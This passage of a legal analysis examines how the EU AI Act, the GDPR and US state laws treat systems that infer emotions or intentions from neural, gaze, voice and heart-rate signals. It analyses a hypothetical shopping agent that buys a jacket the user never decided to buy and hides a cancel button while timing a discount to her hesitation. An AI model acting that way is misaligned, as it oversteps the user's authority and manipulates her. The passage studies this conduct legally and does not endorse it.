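Several things favor this literal reading. The Commission wants "emotions or intentions" interpreted widely, and developers themselves describe their work as decoding intent, as UCLA did in the title of its announcement about AI copilots. The exclusion for gestures covers only "readily apparent" ones, and neither an imagined sentence nor a pinch too slight for an onlooker to notice is readily apparent. The exclusion also doesn't apply when software uses a gesture to infer an intention, which on this reading the wristband does with every pinch.

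But the literal reading would cover too much. Typing rhythm and voice are biometric data, and people who press a key or speak to a phone intend something by it. A voice assistant that processes speech to carry out a request would be hard to distinguish from the wristband. The legislature probably didn't want to put such an assistant in the same category as a camera that detects angry faces.

The Act's reasons for regulating emotion recognition also apply poorly to commands. Recital 44 cites the concern that expressions of emotion vary between cultures and even within one person. A user who has learned to pinch for "buy" has agreed on the signal's meaning beforehand, and researchers can check whether the software interpreted it correctly. She would learn nothing new from a notice that the system is inferring her intentions, because that is what she is trying to make it do. Recital 18's examples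 of "emotions or intentions" are all emotions, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of inner states rather than instructions.

The better reading is therefore that a system infers an intention when it works out something the person has not set out to tell it. On that reading, the definition covers a system that detects the slight tension in the shopper's fingers but not one that responds to the pinch. No legal authority supports this distinction yet, so a maker of assistive devices has to plan for its product falling either inside or outside the definition.

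The literal reading would be expensive for such a maker. A speech implant would count as an emotion recognition system as well as a medical device. A small company that sells EEG spellers without medical claims would need a risk management system, technical documentation, logging and a conformity assessment. Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official standards. Otherwise, an outside body must do the assessment. Those standards were already behind schedule in 2026, so the smallest companies could have to pay for an outside assessment, which is the most expensive procedure.

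The consequences would be much more serious at work. If the ban covers intentions, as the Commission says, and a command reveals an intention, then a paralyzed accountant who types with an EEG headset is using a prohibited system at work. The medical exception would apply only if the headset is a CE-marked medical device. The Commission accepts emotion recognition that helps employees with autism or improves accessibility for blind or deaf people, so it would surely want to protect her too. But if someone needs an exception to be allowed to type, the law probably has a more basic problem. A court can accept the Commission's view that the ban covers intentions or treat commands as intentions, but doing both would be very awkward.

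The narrower reading spares makers these costs, but buyers of a command-only wristband would have no right under the high-risk rules to a declared accuracy figure, even if 13% of its actions were unintended, as in the earlier calculation. Adding a feature could also turn an unregulated device into a high-risk one. Neuralink's self-starting speech decoder, for example, infers an intention to speak that the user hasn't otherwise expressed. A feature that detected the user's frustration after an error and offered to undo the action would infer an emotion. Both help the user, but some makers will leave such features out to avoid the high-risk rules.

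### The ban on manipulation

The rules so far concern what a system infers, whom the company tells and how carefully it tests. Article 5(1)(a) is the Act's most direct rule on what a system does to a person. The European Commission breaks it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
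3. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior. It must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Recital 29 mentions machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality as technologies that could make manipulation easier, because they give more control over the stimuli a person receives. For example, glasses with a display and eye tracking can present an offer and measure how long the wearer looks at it. The software can then change the wording or timing and repeat the process. After enough rounds, the system has learned what influences that wearer, even though no engineer wrote a manipulative rule.

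The Commission says the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques can cover a system that picked them up from its training, even if no human intended the manipulation. A provider can avoid the ban if the manipulative behavior was incidental and it took appropriate precautions. A company that rewards its software for each cancellation it prevents would have trouble arguing that the manipulation was incidental.

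To illustrate the danger of brain interfaces, the Commission imagines a game that players control with headgear that detects brain activity. AI secretly trains a player's brain so that her neural data reveal private information, such as her bank details. The example confirms that the ban covers brain interfaces, but it fits the four conditions poorly, because Article 5(1)(a) concerns decisions that people would not otherwise have made, and the player doesn't decide to reveal anything. The Commission adds that the ban does not apply to brain interfaces designed to be safe and to respect privacy and autonomy.

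The agent's conduct on Thursday meets the first condition. It probably meets the second, since hiding the cancel button while showing a two-minute discount resembles two techniques on the Commission's list, diverting attention and making people impatient. The third is arguable. The Commission takes guidance from EU consumer law, where the test is how a practice would affect an average consumer, but it allows authorities to consider the particular person if the manipulation was personalized, as it was here.

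The case does not meet the fourth condition, significant harm, because she lost only the price of a subscription that she can cancel next week. The Commission considers the number of people affected when it weighs harm, but it also says that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. Suppose a million customers hesitate, the hidden button keeps one in ten of them for three more months, and a month costs €10. The company gains €3 million, and no customer loses more than €30. An American regulator could add up those losses to show a substantial injury, but under the Commission's reading of Article 5(1)(a) they may never amount to a significant harm.

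The ban in Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that distort a person's decisions. The jacket example falls outside it because the agent acted without the shopper making any decision.

Brain stimulation could come within the manipulation ban if it changed what someone chose. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are sounds, images and touches too faint to notice, but it doesn't present the list as complete. A current that alters a person's mood without her awareness is even further from her consciousness than these. There is a strong case that the ban would cover an implant that made its user reckless with money, but a weak one for the sleep headbands. The rules on emotion recognition probably don't apply to the headbands, because sleep is a physical state and the wearer is at home. The manipulation ban doesn't either, even if the sounds they play ruin her sleep, unless those sounds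 affect what she decides once she is awake.

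## Are gaze, voice and heart-rate signals protected when no neural data is collected?

Most systems that infer a feeling or a wish do not measure the nervous system. *The regulation of emotion recognition systems in the EU* (Kolman, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which the main data sources were facial expressions, speech, physiological signals and text. A 2024 review that Kolman also cites lists EEG, heart activity, skin response and eye tracking as the most common physiological signals. Of these, only EEG records brain activity.

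Solove objects to neural-data laws partly because companies can learn so much about a person's mental activity from other data. Victory adds that even browsing history can give clues to what someone is thinking, and argues that laws about the nervous system encourage "neuroessentialism", the idea that neural data is separate from and unlike other sensitive data.

Older laws protect gaze, voice and heart-rate data mainly when the data identify someone or reveal something about their health. A signal that a company uses only to estimate what a person wants often does neither.

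### When a voice is biometric data

The EU's GDPR applies to all personal data, so a company always needs a legal basis for recording a customer's gaze or voice. Article 9 also prohibits processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

Biometric data belong to the GDPR's special categories only when a company processes them to identify someone uniquely. For example, Article 9 applies when a bank compares a caller's voice with a stored voiceprint to check her identity. If the bank runs a second program on the same call to estimate how angry she is, the biometric category doesn't cover that program, although most callers would probably find it more intrusive. The AI Act's wider definition of biometric data doesn't change this.

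The way a person speaks or moves her eyes may be distinctive enough to identify her even if a company never tries. That might bring the data within the GDPR's definition of biometric data. But Article 9 covers biometric data only when the purpose of processing it is to identify someone uniquely, so a company that could identify her but doesn't would be outside the biometric category.

### When a signal reveals health

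The GDPR treats health data as a special category whatever the company's purpose. It defines them as data about physical or mental health that reveal information about a person's health status, and recital 35 includes a person's "physiological or biomedical state". Heart rate is a physiological measurement, so this wording, taken literally, would make every pulse reading health data.

EU data protection authorities have taken a somewhat narrower view. In 2015 advice on apps and devices, they treated raw sensor readings as health data if someone could use them, alone or with other data, to draw a conclusion about a person's health or health risks. A step count from one walk would not normally qualify. Under this test, a watch that stores months of heart-rate readings almost certainly collects health data, while the case of glasses that detect one quickened pulse and erase the reading a second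 later is more debatable.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has extended Article 9 to information that a reader can deduce. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded organization to declare his private interests. An ethics commission would publish the declaration online, with the name of his spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce his sexual orientation from it, so the Court held that publishing it counted as processing special-category data.

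In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court has since held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that a customer's online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even if the medicine is only probably for that customer. A company that infers depression from someone's voice therefore can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that its software is often wrong.

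These rulings help only if the inference reveals information in one of the GDPR's special categories. Wanting a jacket isn't in any of them, so even a perfect inference from a shopper's gaze would be ordinary personal data. Stress is harder to classify. Weeks of severe stress would reveal something about a person's mental health, but the moment of hesitation the agent detected on Thursday may reveal very little.

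It is also unclear how far the Court would extend Article 9 to signals that could reveal sensitive information nobody has extracted. In C-184/20, the Court asked whether the data were liable to reveal sensitive information, and it didn't require anyone to have inferred it. But a specialist might be able to detect early Parkinson's disease in a voice recording. If that possibility were enough, every voicemail would be health data, which can't be what the legislature intended. The most workable reading is that Article 9 applies when the company's own processing produces the sensitive information or makes it easy for others to deduce. The Court has not had to decide this question for bodily signals.

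### The bank that ranked its angry customers

Hungary's data protection authority has dealt with software that inferred emotions from voices and influenced what a company did next. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, republished the Hungarian authority's summary of the case, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

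Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each customer's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the ranking to choose which customers to call back and ask what was wrong. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. According to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, the bank also used the analysis to rate the quality of work and make its call handlers more efficient.

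The bank did not tell customers about the emotional analysis or give them a way to object to it. It relied on its legitimate interests, a legal basis that requires a company to weigh its own interests against those of the people affected. In its impact assessment, the bank acknowledged a high risk to customers' rights, but neither that assessment nor the weighing of interests contained any real measure to reduce the risk.

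In February 2022 the authority found that the bank had violated the GDPR's rules on lawful processing, purpose limitation, transparency, the right to object and data protection by design. It ordered the bank to stop processing customers' emotional states and to continue the remaining analysis only if it complied with the GDPR. It also fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000), which CMS lists as the highest GDPR fine in Hungary.

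The authority did not find that the bank had violated Article 9. The ordinary rules were enough to stop the practice, which is encouraging for people whose gaze or tone of voice falls outside the special categories, but they did little to prevent it. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) reports that the investigation covered more than three years of processing, from May 2018 to September 2021. The authority learned of the analysis only through another case.

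The authority also didn't have to show that the software had misjudged anyone in order to fine the bank. It did warn that AI's results are difficult to check and may be biased. A customer with a serious complaint but a calm voice, for example, could have been ranked near the bottom of the list and never received a call. The bank might have been able to keep ranking customers if it had informed them, let them object and reduced the risks.

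### Decisions without a human

Article 22 is the GDPR provision that comes closest to regulating how a system acts on these signals. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Lewis Silkin describes the bank's analysis as automated decision-making, but the authority did not list Article 22 among the violations, and the bank's employees chose whom to call.

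Article 22 can apply even when a human takes the last step. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German bank refused a woman a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise nobody would owe her Article 22's protections. The same reasoning might have applied to Budapest Bank's ranking if employees had simply called the first fifty names on the list each day. Even then, Article 22 probably wouldn't have covered the ranking, since getting or not getting a call about a complaint is rarely as significant as being refused a loan.

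The GDPR doesn't define a significant effect. Recital 71 gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities ask whether a decision could:

- significantly affect a person's circumstances, behavior or choices,
- have a prolonged or permanent effect on her, or
- in the most extreme cases, exclude her or discriminate against her.

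*SCHUFA* fits the purchasing agent well. The second company's agent buys anything the device company scores above 0.80, so it draws on the score about as strongly as possible. The device company would therefore have trouble arguing that it only supplies estimates. As under Chile's new law, the unwanted purchase probably counts as a significant effect.

The companies' better answer is that she made the decision and the agent only carried it out. That seems right for the shoes, which she bought with a pinch. For the jacket, it assumes that a long look and tense fingers expressed a decision to buy, which the companies would have to prove. If those signals didn't express one, only the software decided to buy the jacket.

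Article 22 would still permit that decision if it was necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorized it, or if she explicitly consented. If the companies rely on a contract or consent, she must be able to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the outcome. If the decision relies on special-category data, the companies need her explicit consent or a substantial public interest based in law, and a contract alone is not enough. This stricter rule might well apply to an agent that used her heart rate to decide when she was excited enough to buy, but probably not to one that used only her gaze.

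The discount that the agent timed to her hesitation on Thursday is less likely to fall under Article 22. Under the authorities' guidelines, targeted advertising usually has no significant effect, but intrusive targeting that exploits a person's known vulnerabilities can. One of their examples is someone in financial difficulty who repeatedly sees advertisements for high-interest loans and may take on more debt. Keeping one subscription is much less serious, though the same tactic might have a significant effect on a compulsive gambler.

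### What the pending EU reform would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. None of the changes is law yet. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February, after which the two sides will negotiate.

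The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would not close the main gap in protection. It restates that biometric data serve to identify someone or verify a claimed identity, so data used to read emotions without identifying anyone would still not count as biometric. It also keeps Article 9's list of special categories unchanged, which preserves the basis for the Court's rulings on inferences. Governments may have changed details of the draft between June and October.

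The draft would add two exceptions to Article 9. The first would allow a company to verify a person's identity biometrically, for example before a payment, if that person alone controls the data or the means of checking them. The second would cover special-category data that remain in an AI system or its training data incidentally, despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. The second exception would not cover special-category data that a system acquires from people while in use, or a system that makes more than incidental use of such data about someone's voice, so a company that sells mood detection couldn't rely on it.

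The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which companies may make automated decisions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed signs that governments had dropped changes to the article's structure. The June draft keeps the right not to be subject to such decisions, but it also keeps a clarification that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would weaken the woman's argument that the jacket purchase was unnecessary because the agent could have asked her.

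Gaze and voice recordings may be affected more when they are used as training data. According to Rudl, the governments' position would let companies rely on their legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, subject to a right to object. A maker of eye-tracking glasses could then argue more confidently that it may use its customers' ordinary gaze data to train a model that better predicts what they want.

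### Faces, voices and eyes in Illinois

The best-known American biometric law is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company must give notice and obtain a written release before it collects a "biometric identifier". The Act limits that term to fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the iris or retina, and scans that capture the geometry of a person's face or hand. People can sue without showing that the violation harmed them, and can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly.

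Gaze direction isn't on the Act's list. An eye tracker follows the pupil and doesn't need to read the pattern of the iris. Apple's Vision Pro headset can do both, tracking the wearer's eyes to select items on its display and scanning the iris to unlock. The Act would most naturally cover the iris scan but not the tracking, even though the tracking shows what interests the wearer.

A plaintiff could argue that an eye tracker scans the geometry of her face to find her eyes. Truck drivers made a similar claim against Lytx, which sells dashboard cameras that detect distracted driving. Lytx settled, so the case produced no final ruling on whether software that detects inattention is covered.

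*Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) is a further obstacle for such plaintiffs. Facebook had created numerical "face signatures" from photographs of non-users to check whether the faces matched any user. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the Act didn't cover these signatures because they couldn't identify anyone. The Act's definition of a biometric identifier doesn't expressly require that it be able to identify someone, and a federal court's reading doesn't bind the Illinois courts. But the court's reading of the word "identifier" is plausible, and it would exclude most software that classifies expressions or tracks eye movements.

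Voice cases have depended on the same distinction. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a customer claimed that an automated drive-through assistant had extracted features such as his voice's pitch and volume. The Act covers voiceprints but not mere recordings, and a federal judge let the claim proceed because those allegations could describe a voiceprint. In December 2025 a woman sued Fireflies.AI, whose assistant transcribes online meetings, alleging that it made voiceprints to tell speakers apart. Glasses that respond only to their wearer may need to distinguish speakers in a similar way, and they would also pick up the voices of people nearby who have never signed a release.

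Since 1978, California has required a person's express written consent before anyone uses a system that examines her voiceprint or voice stress patterns to determine whether she is telling the truth. Unusually, the law applies to inferring truthfulness rather than to identifying the speaker. It wouldn't cover software that only detects hesitation, but it might cover a company that analyzes a customer's voice to judge whether she really means her request to cancel.

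### Vital signs and inferences in Washington and California

Of these laws, Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, protects heart rate most clearly. It covers data that identify a consumer's past, present or future physical or mental health status, and lists bodily functions and vital signs among its examples. The state attorney general explains in guidance that buying deodorant doesn't normally create health data, but an app that tracks perspiration, much as skin-response sensors do, collects it.

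The Act also covers health information that a company infers from non-health data, including by machine learning. If software estimated from a woman's gaze and voice that she had an anxiety disorder, the Act would protect that estimate. It does not cover inferences unrelated to health, such as a passing preference for a jacket.

A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs the data to provide something the consumer asked for. That exception would probably cover heart-rate readings for a fitness display, but it would be unlikely to cover a discount timed to a consumer's rising pulse, which she never asked for. Consumers can sue under the state's consumer protection law, but they have to show injury to their business or property. An unwanted $140 charge could count if the consumer can connect it to the unlawful use of her data. The first private suit under the Act, filed against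 Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data from phone apps, so it didn't test how the Act applies to vital signs.

California's definition of biometric information covers data only if they are used, or intended for use, to establish a person's identity. These data can include iris images and voice recordings from which someone could extract an identifying template, as well as sleep, health and exercise data that contain identifying information. The state's original 2018 law covered data that could be used to establish identity, but a 2020 ballot measure narrowed it. Data that a company collects and analyzes about a consumer's health are sensitive in California even if they identify nobody.

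California also counts inferences about a consumer's preferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. The woman could therefore ask for the score of 0.82 even if the gaze data behind it had no special status.

The table compares only special protection. Signals marked "not covered" or conditionally covered may still be ordinary personal data under the GDPR and California's privacy law.

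| Signal | GDPR special categories | Illinois biometric law | Washington health-data law | California sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | Only if it identifies or reveals health | Not covered | Only if it identifies or reveals health | Only if it identifies or reveals health |
| Iris or retina scan | Only if it identifies or reveals health | Covered | Only if it identifies or reveals health | Only if it identifies or reveals health |
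| Tone of voice | Only if it identifies or reveals health | Only if it identifies | Only if it identifies or reveals health | Only if it identifies or reveals health |
| Heart rate | Only if it reveals health | Not covered | Covered | Only if it reveals health |
| Skin response | Only if it reveals health | Not covered | Covered | Only if it reveals health |

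## Which US measures regulate what the system does, and not only what it collects?

A 2026 Vermont bill would have required manufacturers to get consent for the actions a brain-computer interface performs. California later banned employers from using AI to read workers' emotions or collect their neural data. Some states also have general rules on automated decisions, which apply whether or not a system uses bodily signals.

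### Vermont's rule on bypassing a decision

Representative Brian Cina and 13 cosponsors introduced H.814, *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026), in the Vermont House. The bill also dealt with mental health chatbots and health insurers. As introduced, section 1894 would have stopped a manufacturer from letting its BCI "bypass the conscious decision making" of anyone who had not given specific, written informed consent, meaning consent for "each and every category of action" that the device performed.

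The bill defined conscious decision making as making a deliberate decision with awareness and intention. Before consenting, a person had to know the nature, benefits, risks and consequences of what she was agreeing to, and the manufacturer had to keep a record of her consent. An agent, guardian or surrogate could consent on her behalf. She or her representative could revoke consent at any time, and revoking it had to be at least as easy as giving it.

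A violation would have counted as an unfair or deceptive practice under Vermont's Consumer Protection Act, with a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Both the attorney general and consumers could have sued, and consumers can recover attorney's fees under that act.

The bill did not specify how broad a category of action could be. If "controlling a computer" counted as one category, a single signature would cover everything from opening YouTube to spending money, but requiring a separate signature for every kind of click would be impractical. A sensible court would probably have grouped actions by their consequences, for example by separating typing from payments.

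### A definition about stimulation and a rule about decisions

Section 1894 was headed "consciousness bypass limitations". The bill defined a consciousness bypass as using neurotechnology to manipulate brain activity with electrical or optical stimuli, without the person's conscious awareness. This definition doesn't cover a decoder that only reads brain signals or a sleep headband that plays sounds.

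But the main prohibition in section 1894 didn't use the defined term. It covered bypassing a person's *conscious decision making*, which a device can do without stimulating anything. The robotic arm that Bhattacharjee and colleagues imagine would start to move before its user had made a deliberate decision. Neuralink's self-starting speech decoder is less clear-cut, because the participant does want to speak but no longer decides when decoding begins.

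The text favors the broader reading, apart from the heading and the definition, which the arm's manufacturer could have cited to argue that the whole section covered only stimulation. In the section's rules, the drafters used "consciousness bypass" only to provide that consent obtained through one is not informed consent. They also defined conscious decision making separately, which they would not have needed to do if they had meant only stimulation.

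The definition of a brain-computer interface was a bigger problem, because it required a device to let its user interact with a computer "by means of brain activity only". An implant that stimulates the brain to treat depression and takes no commands doesn't do this, so section 1894 would have missed some of the devices that best fit the definition of a consciousness bypass.

The word "only" would also have excluded devices that combine brain signals with other inputs, so a manufacturer could have avoided the rule by adding an eye tracker. LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* describes one such device, a headset from the start-up Cognixion that people with ALS operate with their head movements, eyes and brain signals.

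The woman's wristband and glasses would have been outside the definition too, because they read muscles, gaze and voice. If she had been using a brain implant instead, and its decoder had scored her desire for the jacket at 0.82, the purchase would have bypassed her conscious decision making, because she had not decided to buy it. The implant's manufacturer would have needed her written consent to purchases, and a default spending limit in an app would not have been enough.

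But section 1894 bound only the manufacturer of the interface, so the company that operates the agent would have had no duty under it. And if she had signed a form covering purchases, the system could have bought her a jacket every week without asking. The section probably would not have covered the hidden cancel button on Thursday either, because the agent influenced her conscious decision to keep the subscription but did not bypass it.

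### From rules to a list of rights

Pauzauskie (2026), the neurologist behind Colorado's law, supported the limits on consciousness bypass in written testimony that February, calling the rule on consent obtained through a bypass "a profound and necessary safeguard". Winters (2026), of the Vermont Medical Society, told the House Health Care Committee that guardrails for neural data were a thoughtful goal. In April, Barnard (2026), the society's executive director, repeated the praise to a Senate committee but urged it to consider how the bill would fit with existing rules.

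The House had probably cut section 1894 by then, since the version it passed was six pages long, down from 32 as introduced. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.814 (Act 101)* (2026) lists witnesses including doctors, psychologists, state officials and two representatives of the Neurorights Foundation, but no device manufacturer. Manufacturers' testimony therefore doesn't explain the cut, though they may have objected in private.

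The enacted law asks the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to recommend further protections and "proposed definitions for relevant terminology". It therefore seems more likely that legislators accepted the bill's aims but not its definitions, which is understandable because the definitions fit the main rule badly.

Vermont's governor signed the bill as Act 101 on May 18, 2026. The act recognizes a right to change one's decision about neurotechnology, along with rights to mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought and nondiscrimination in neurotechnology, which replaced "cognitive liberty" in the introduced bill. Two more rights concern what a technology does to a person. They protect against interventions in the mind or manipulation of brain activity, and against unauthorized changes to mental functions "critical to personality".

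Act 101 has no definitions, consent procedure or penalty for these rights. Its wording is also loose, because it protects against manipulation only when unauthorized but against "neurotechnological interventions of the mind" without that limit. Read literally, the second protection would apply even to a brain stimulator that a patient had requested.

A court could still give the list some effect, as Chile's Supreme Court did with a constitutional paragraph that lacked an implementing statute. But Chile has a fast procedure for constitutional claims, while someone who sued under Act 101 would first have to persuade a Vermont judge that the act lets individuals sue. The council's report is due by January 15, 2027, so legislators could return to the matter next year.

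Minnesota legislators proposed similar wording before Vermont did, including in a 2023 bill, SF 1110. No such bill appears to have become law in Minnesota, so courts have had no chance to interpret a ban on bypassing a person's decisions.

### California's ban on reading emotions and nerves at work

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on September 30, 2026. The law sets no starting date of its own, so California's usual date of January 1, 2027 applies. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees for two purposes:

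- to recognize, infer or predict a person's emotional state
- to collect neural data

The ban applies to public and private employers, even if the employee consents. A "workplace surveillance tool" can be almost any device or program that collects data about employees, unless a person is observing them directly.

In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), the California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, gives the example of software that MetLife and Humana used to check whether call-center workers sounded happy and receptive. Supervisors received a report on which workers had needed the most suggestions. Software that infers a worker's mood from her voice will be illegal under the new law. A vendor might argue that its product measures only how cheerful the worker sounds to customers. AB 1883 has no exclusion like the EU's for merely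 detecting expressions, so the outcome would depend on whether a court regarded a cheerful tone as evidence of an emotional state.

The ban on neural data will affect the kinds of experiments that some large companies have tried. According to LAist, Emotiv says that SAP used its technology to personalize training, Dell used it to personalize employees' breaks, and the real-estate company JLL used it to study office layouts. Emotiv says companies should collect such data only with consent. From January, a California employer will not be able to collect it with an AI surveillance tool even with employees' consent, unless an exception applies.

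Dell's experiment came closest to a system that acts on workers, because it used their brain data to change their working day, including their breaks. AB 1883 would stop such a system only by banning the collection of brain data, so it would not stop one that scheduled the same breaks from keystrokes.

The law expressly does not prohibit using a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the two bans. An employer would read this as permitting any safety tool, even one that collects neural data. A union could argue that the final condition also applies to safety tools. The employer's reading is more natural, because the union's would make the words about safety redundant.

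The versions of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) give mixed evidence on whether safety tools may infer emotions or collect neural data. The April text allowed these tools only if they did neither, and the enacted law no longer clearly states that condition. But another draft exempted safety uses outright, and legislators removed that exemption too.

If the employer's reading is right, mining and trucking companies can keep using SmartCap, a headband that measures fatigue by EEG. LAist mentions reports that a power company in China sent workers home or took them off critical posts after warnings from sensors in their hats. A California employer could defend doing the same as a safety measure, even if the worker lost a day's pay. Alexander Kies, a researcher at RWTH Aachen University, expects employers to start by monitoring fatigue and later use brain data for management decisions.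 The safety allowance doesn't cover that use, but enforcing the limit would depend on someone noticing the change.

A second exemption covers work on aircraft and on national security, military, space and defense products. It applies only to operations under a federal law, regulation or binding contract, and only where the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply.

AB 1883 caps the penalty at $500 for each violation but doesn't define a violation, so using one illegal tool on 1,000 employees could cost an employer $500 or $500,000. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law and seek injunctions and punitive damages. The text lets an employee "recover" the penalty, but the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* notes that amendments in a Senate committee struck workers' right to sue, so an employee will probably depend on an official to bring the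 case.

### How the bill narrowed

Legislators removed several of the bill's original bans before passing it.

| | Version of April 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Workers, including independent contractors | Employees |
| Technology | Surveillance tools in general | Surveillance tools that use AI |
| Emotional states | No inferences | No recognition, inferences or predictions |
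| Neural data | No collection | No collection |
| Union organizing and other protected activity | No inferences | No specific ban |
| Gait | No inferences | No specific ban |
| Facial recognition | Only to unlock devices or secure areas | No specific ban |
| Enforcement | Labor Commissioner, prosecutors, workers and their representatives | Labor Commissioner and prosecutors |

Employers had argued that the April version would outlaw ordinary equipment. Security cameras keep recording during a strike, for example, and the footage might identify workers engaged in protected activity. Local governments worried about key fobs and ID badges. These objections were strongest against the ban on inferring protected activity, which legislators dropped.

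Business groups also wanted to keep tools that detect shouting, unsafe driving or inappropriate behavior toward customers. Many of these could still be used under the enacted law. Software can detect a loud voice without inferring that the speaker is angry, and the safety allowance should help with driving tools. Software that infers whether a worker has become hostile to a customer is much riskier for the employer.

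The unions argued that the tools are intrusive and often unreliable, and might wrongly label a worker's way of speaking "aggressive". Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued that workers need more protection than consumers because employers have more power over them.

The case for banning neural data is more precautionary. Nita Farahany, a Duke University professor who advises legislators on mental privacy, told CalMatters that neural data currently reveals less about workers than their keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate. Isaac Bryan, the bill's author, said he wanted to avoid "horror stories" by acting before the technology became common at work.

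### Intentions, attention and devices that workers want

AB 1883 does not ban inferring intentions. Software that uses an employee's gaze and typing to predict that she will resign falls outside the bans on inferring emotions and collecting neural data, as long as it does not estimate how she feels or collect neural data. The European Commission, by contrast, reads the EU's workplace ban as covering intentions.

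The April version of AB 1883 forbade employers from predicting whether a worker would join a union, but the current version does not. Unions had complained about Perceptyx, a survey company that claimed it could create a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups of workers were most likely to organize. Labor law may still stop an employer from punishing those workers.

Another gap in AB 1883 concerns attention monitoring. According to the committee's analysis, some employers use webcams to judge from eye movements and facial expressions whether workers are paying attention. AB 1883 doesn't define "emotional state", and attention isn't obviously one. An employer might therefore be free to measure attention with a webcam, even though the law bans measuring it with an EEG headband.

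The ban on collecting neural data may also cover devices that workers use to control machines. For example, a warehouse might give employees sEMG wristbands so that they can scroll through orders while their hands are full. The decoder uses AI, the band collects data about employees, and the law's definition of neural data includes the peripheral nervous system. Under a literal reading, the employer is using a surveillance tool to collect neural data, even if it only wants to detect a pinch.

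The employer could argue, as a manufacturer might under the state privacy laws, that the band measures muscles. A better argument is that the band falls outside the words "on employees", because employees use it on a computer. That argument weakens if managers can see the recordings or statistics derived from them.

The stakes are higher for someone who can't work without such a device. Cognixion's headset lets people with ALS write to colleagues on Slack and send email through Outlook. If an employee brings her own headset and the employer never receives its data, it's hard to say that the employer is using a surveillance tool. If the employer buys the headset for her, the literal text creates much the same problem as the EU ban does for the paralyzed accountant.

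California separately requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers, and a court would probably interpret AB 1883 to permit this accommodation. The legislature could have settled the matter with one sentence allowing devices that an employee chooses to control. Without that sentence, a cautious employer would pick a headset that processes the signals locally and keeps them from management.

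### Automated decisions at work

SB 947, which Newsom signed on the same day, applies when an employer uses a system's output to discipline or dismiss someone. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, describes it as a guarantee that real people review such decisions. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system. When they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A law-firm alert, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, adds that the employer must give notice and says these duties begin on July 1, 2027.

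These duties don't depend on the type of signal. If a webcam system rated a worker as inattentive and a program recommended dismissing her, SB 947 would apply even if AB 1883 did not. Having a human approve the score wouldn't satisfy SB 947, because corroboration requires other information. But a system that only rearranged her breaks or the order of her tasks would probably fall outside the bill, because neither change is ordinarily a disciplinary decision.

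In 2025 Newsom vetoed SB 7, an earlier version of SB 947, as too broad, although its supporters had already removed the references to neural data to win votes. Business groups made a similar objection to SB 947. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint about "overly broad definitions or undefined standards".

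### Why a purchase is not a "significant decision"

California's privacy agency finalized rules on automated decisions in 2025, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*, and businesses that already make such decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in a "significant decision", meaning one that provides or denies someone financial or lending services, housing, education, work or health care. The business must give notice beforehand, explain its use of the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

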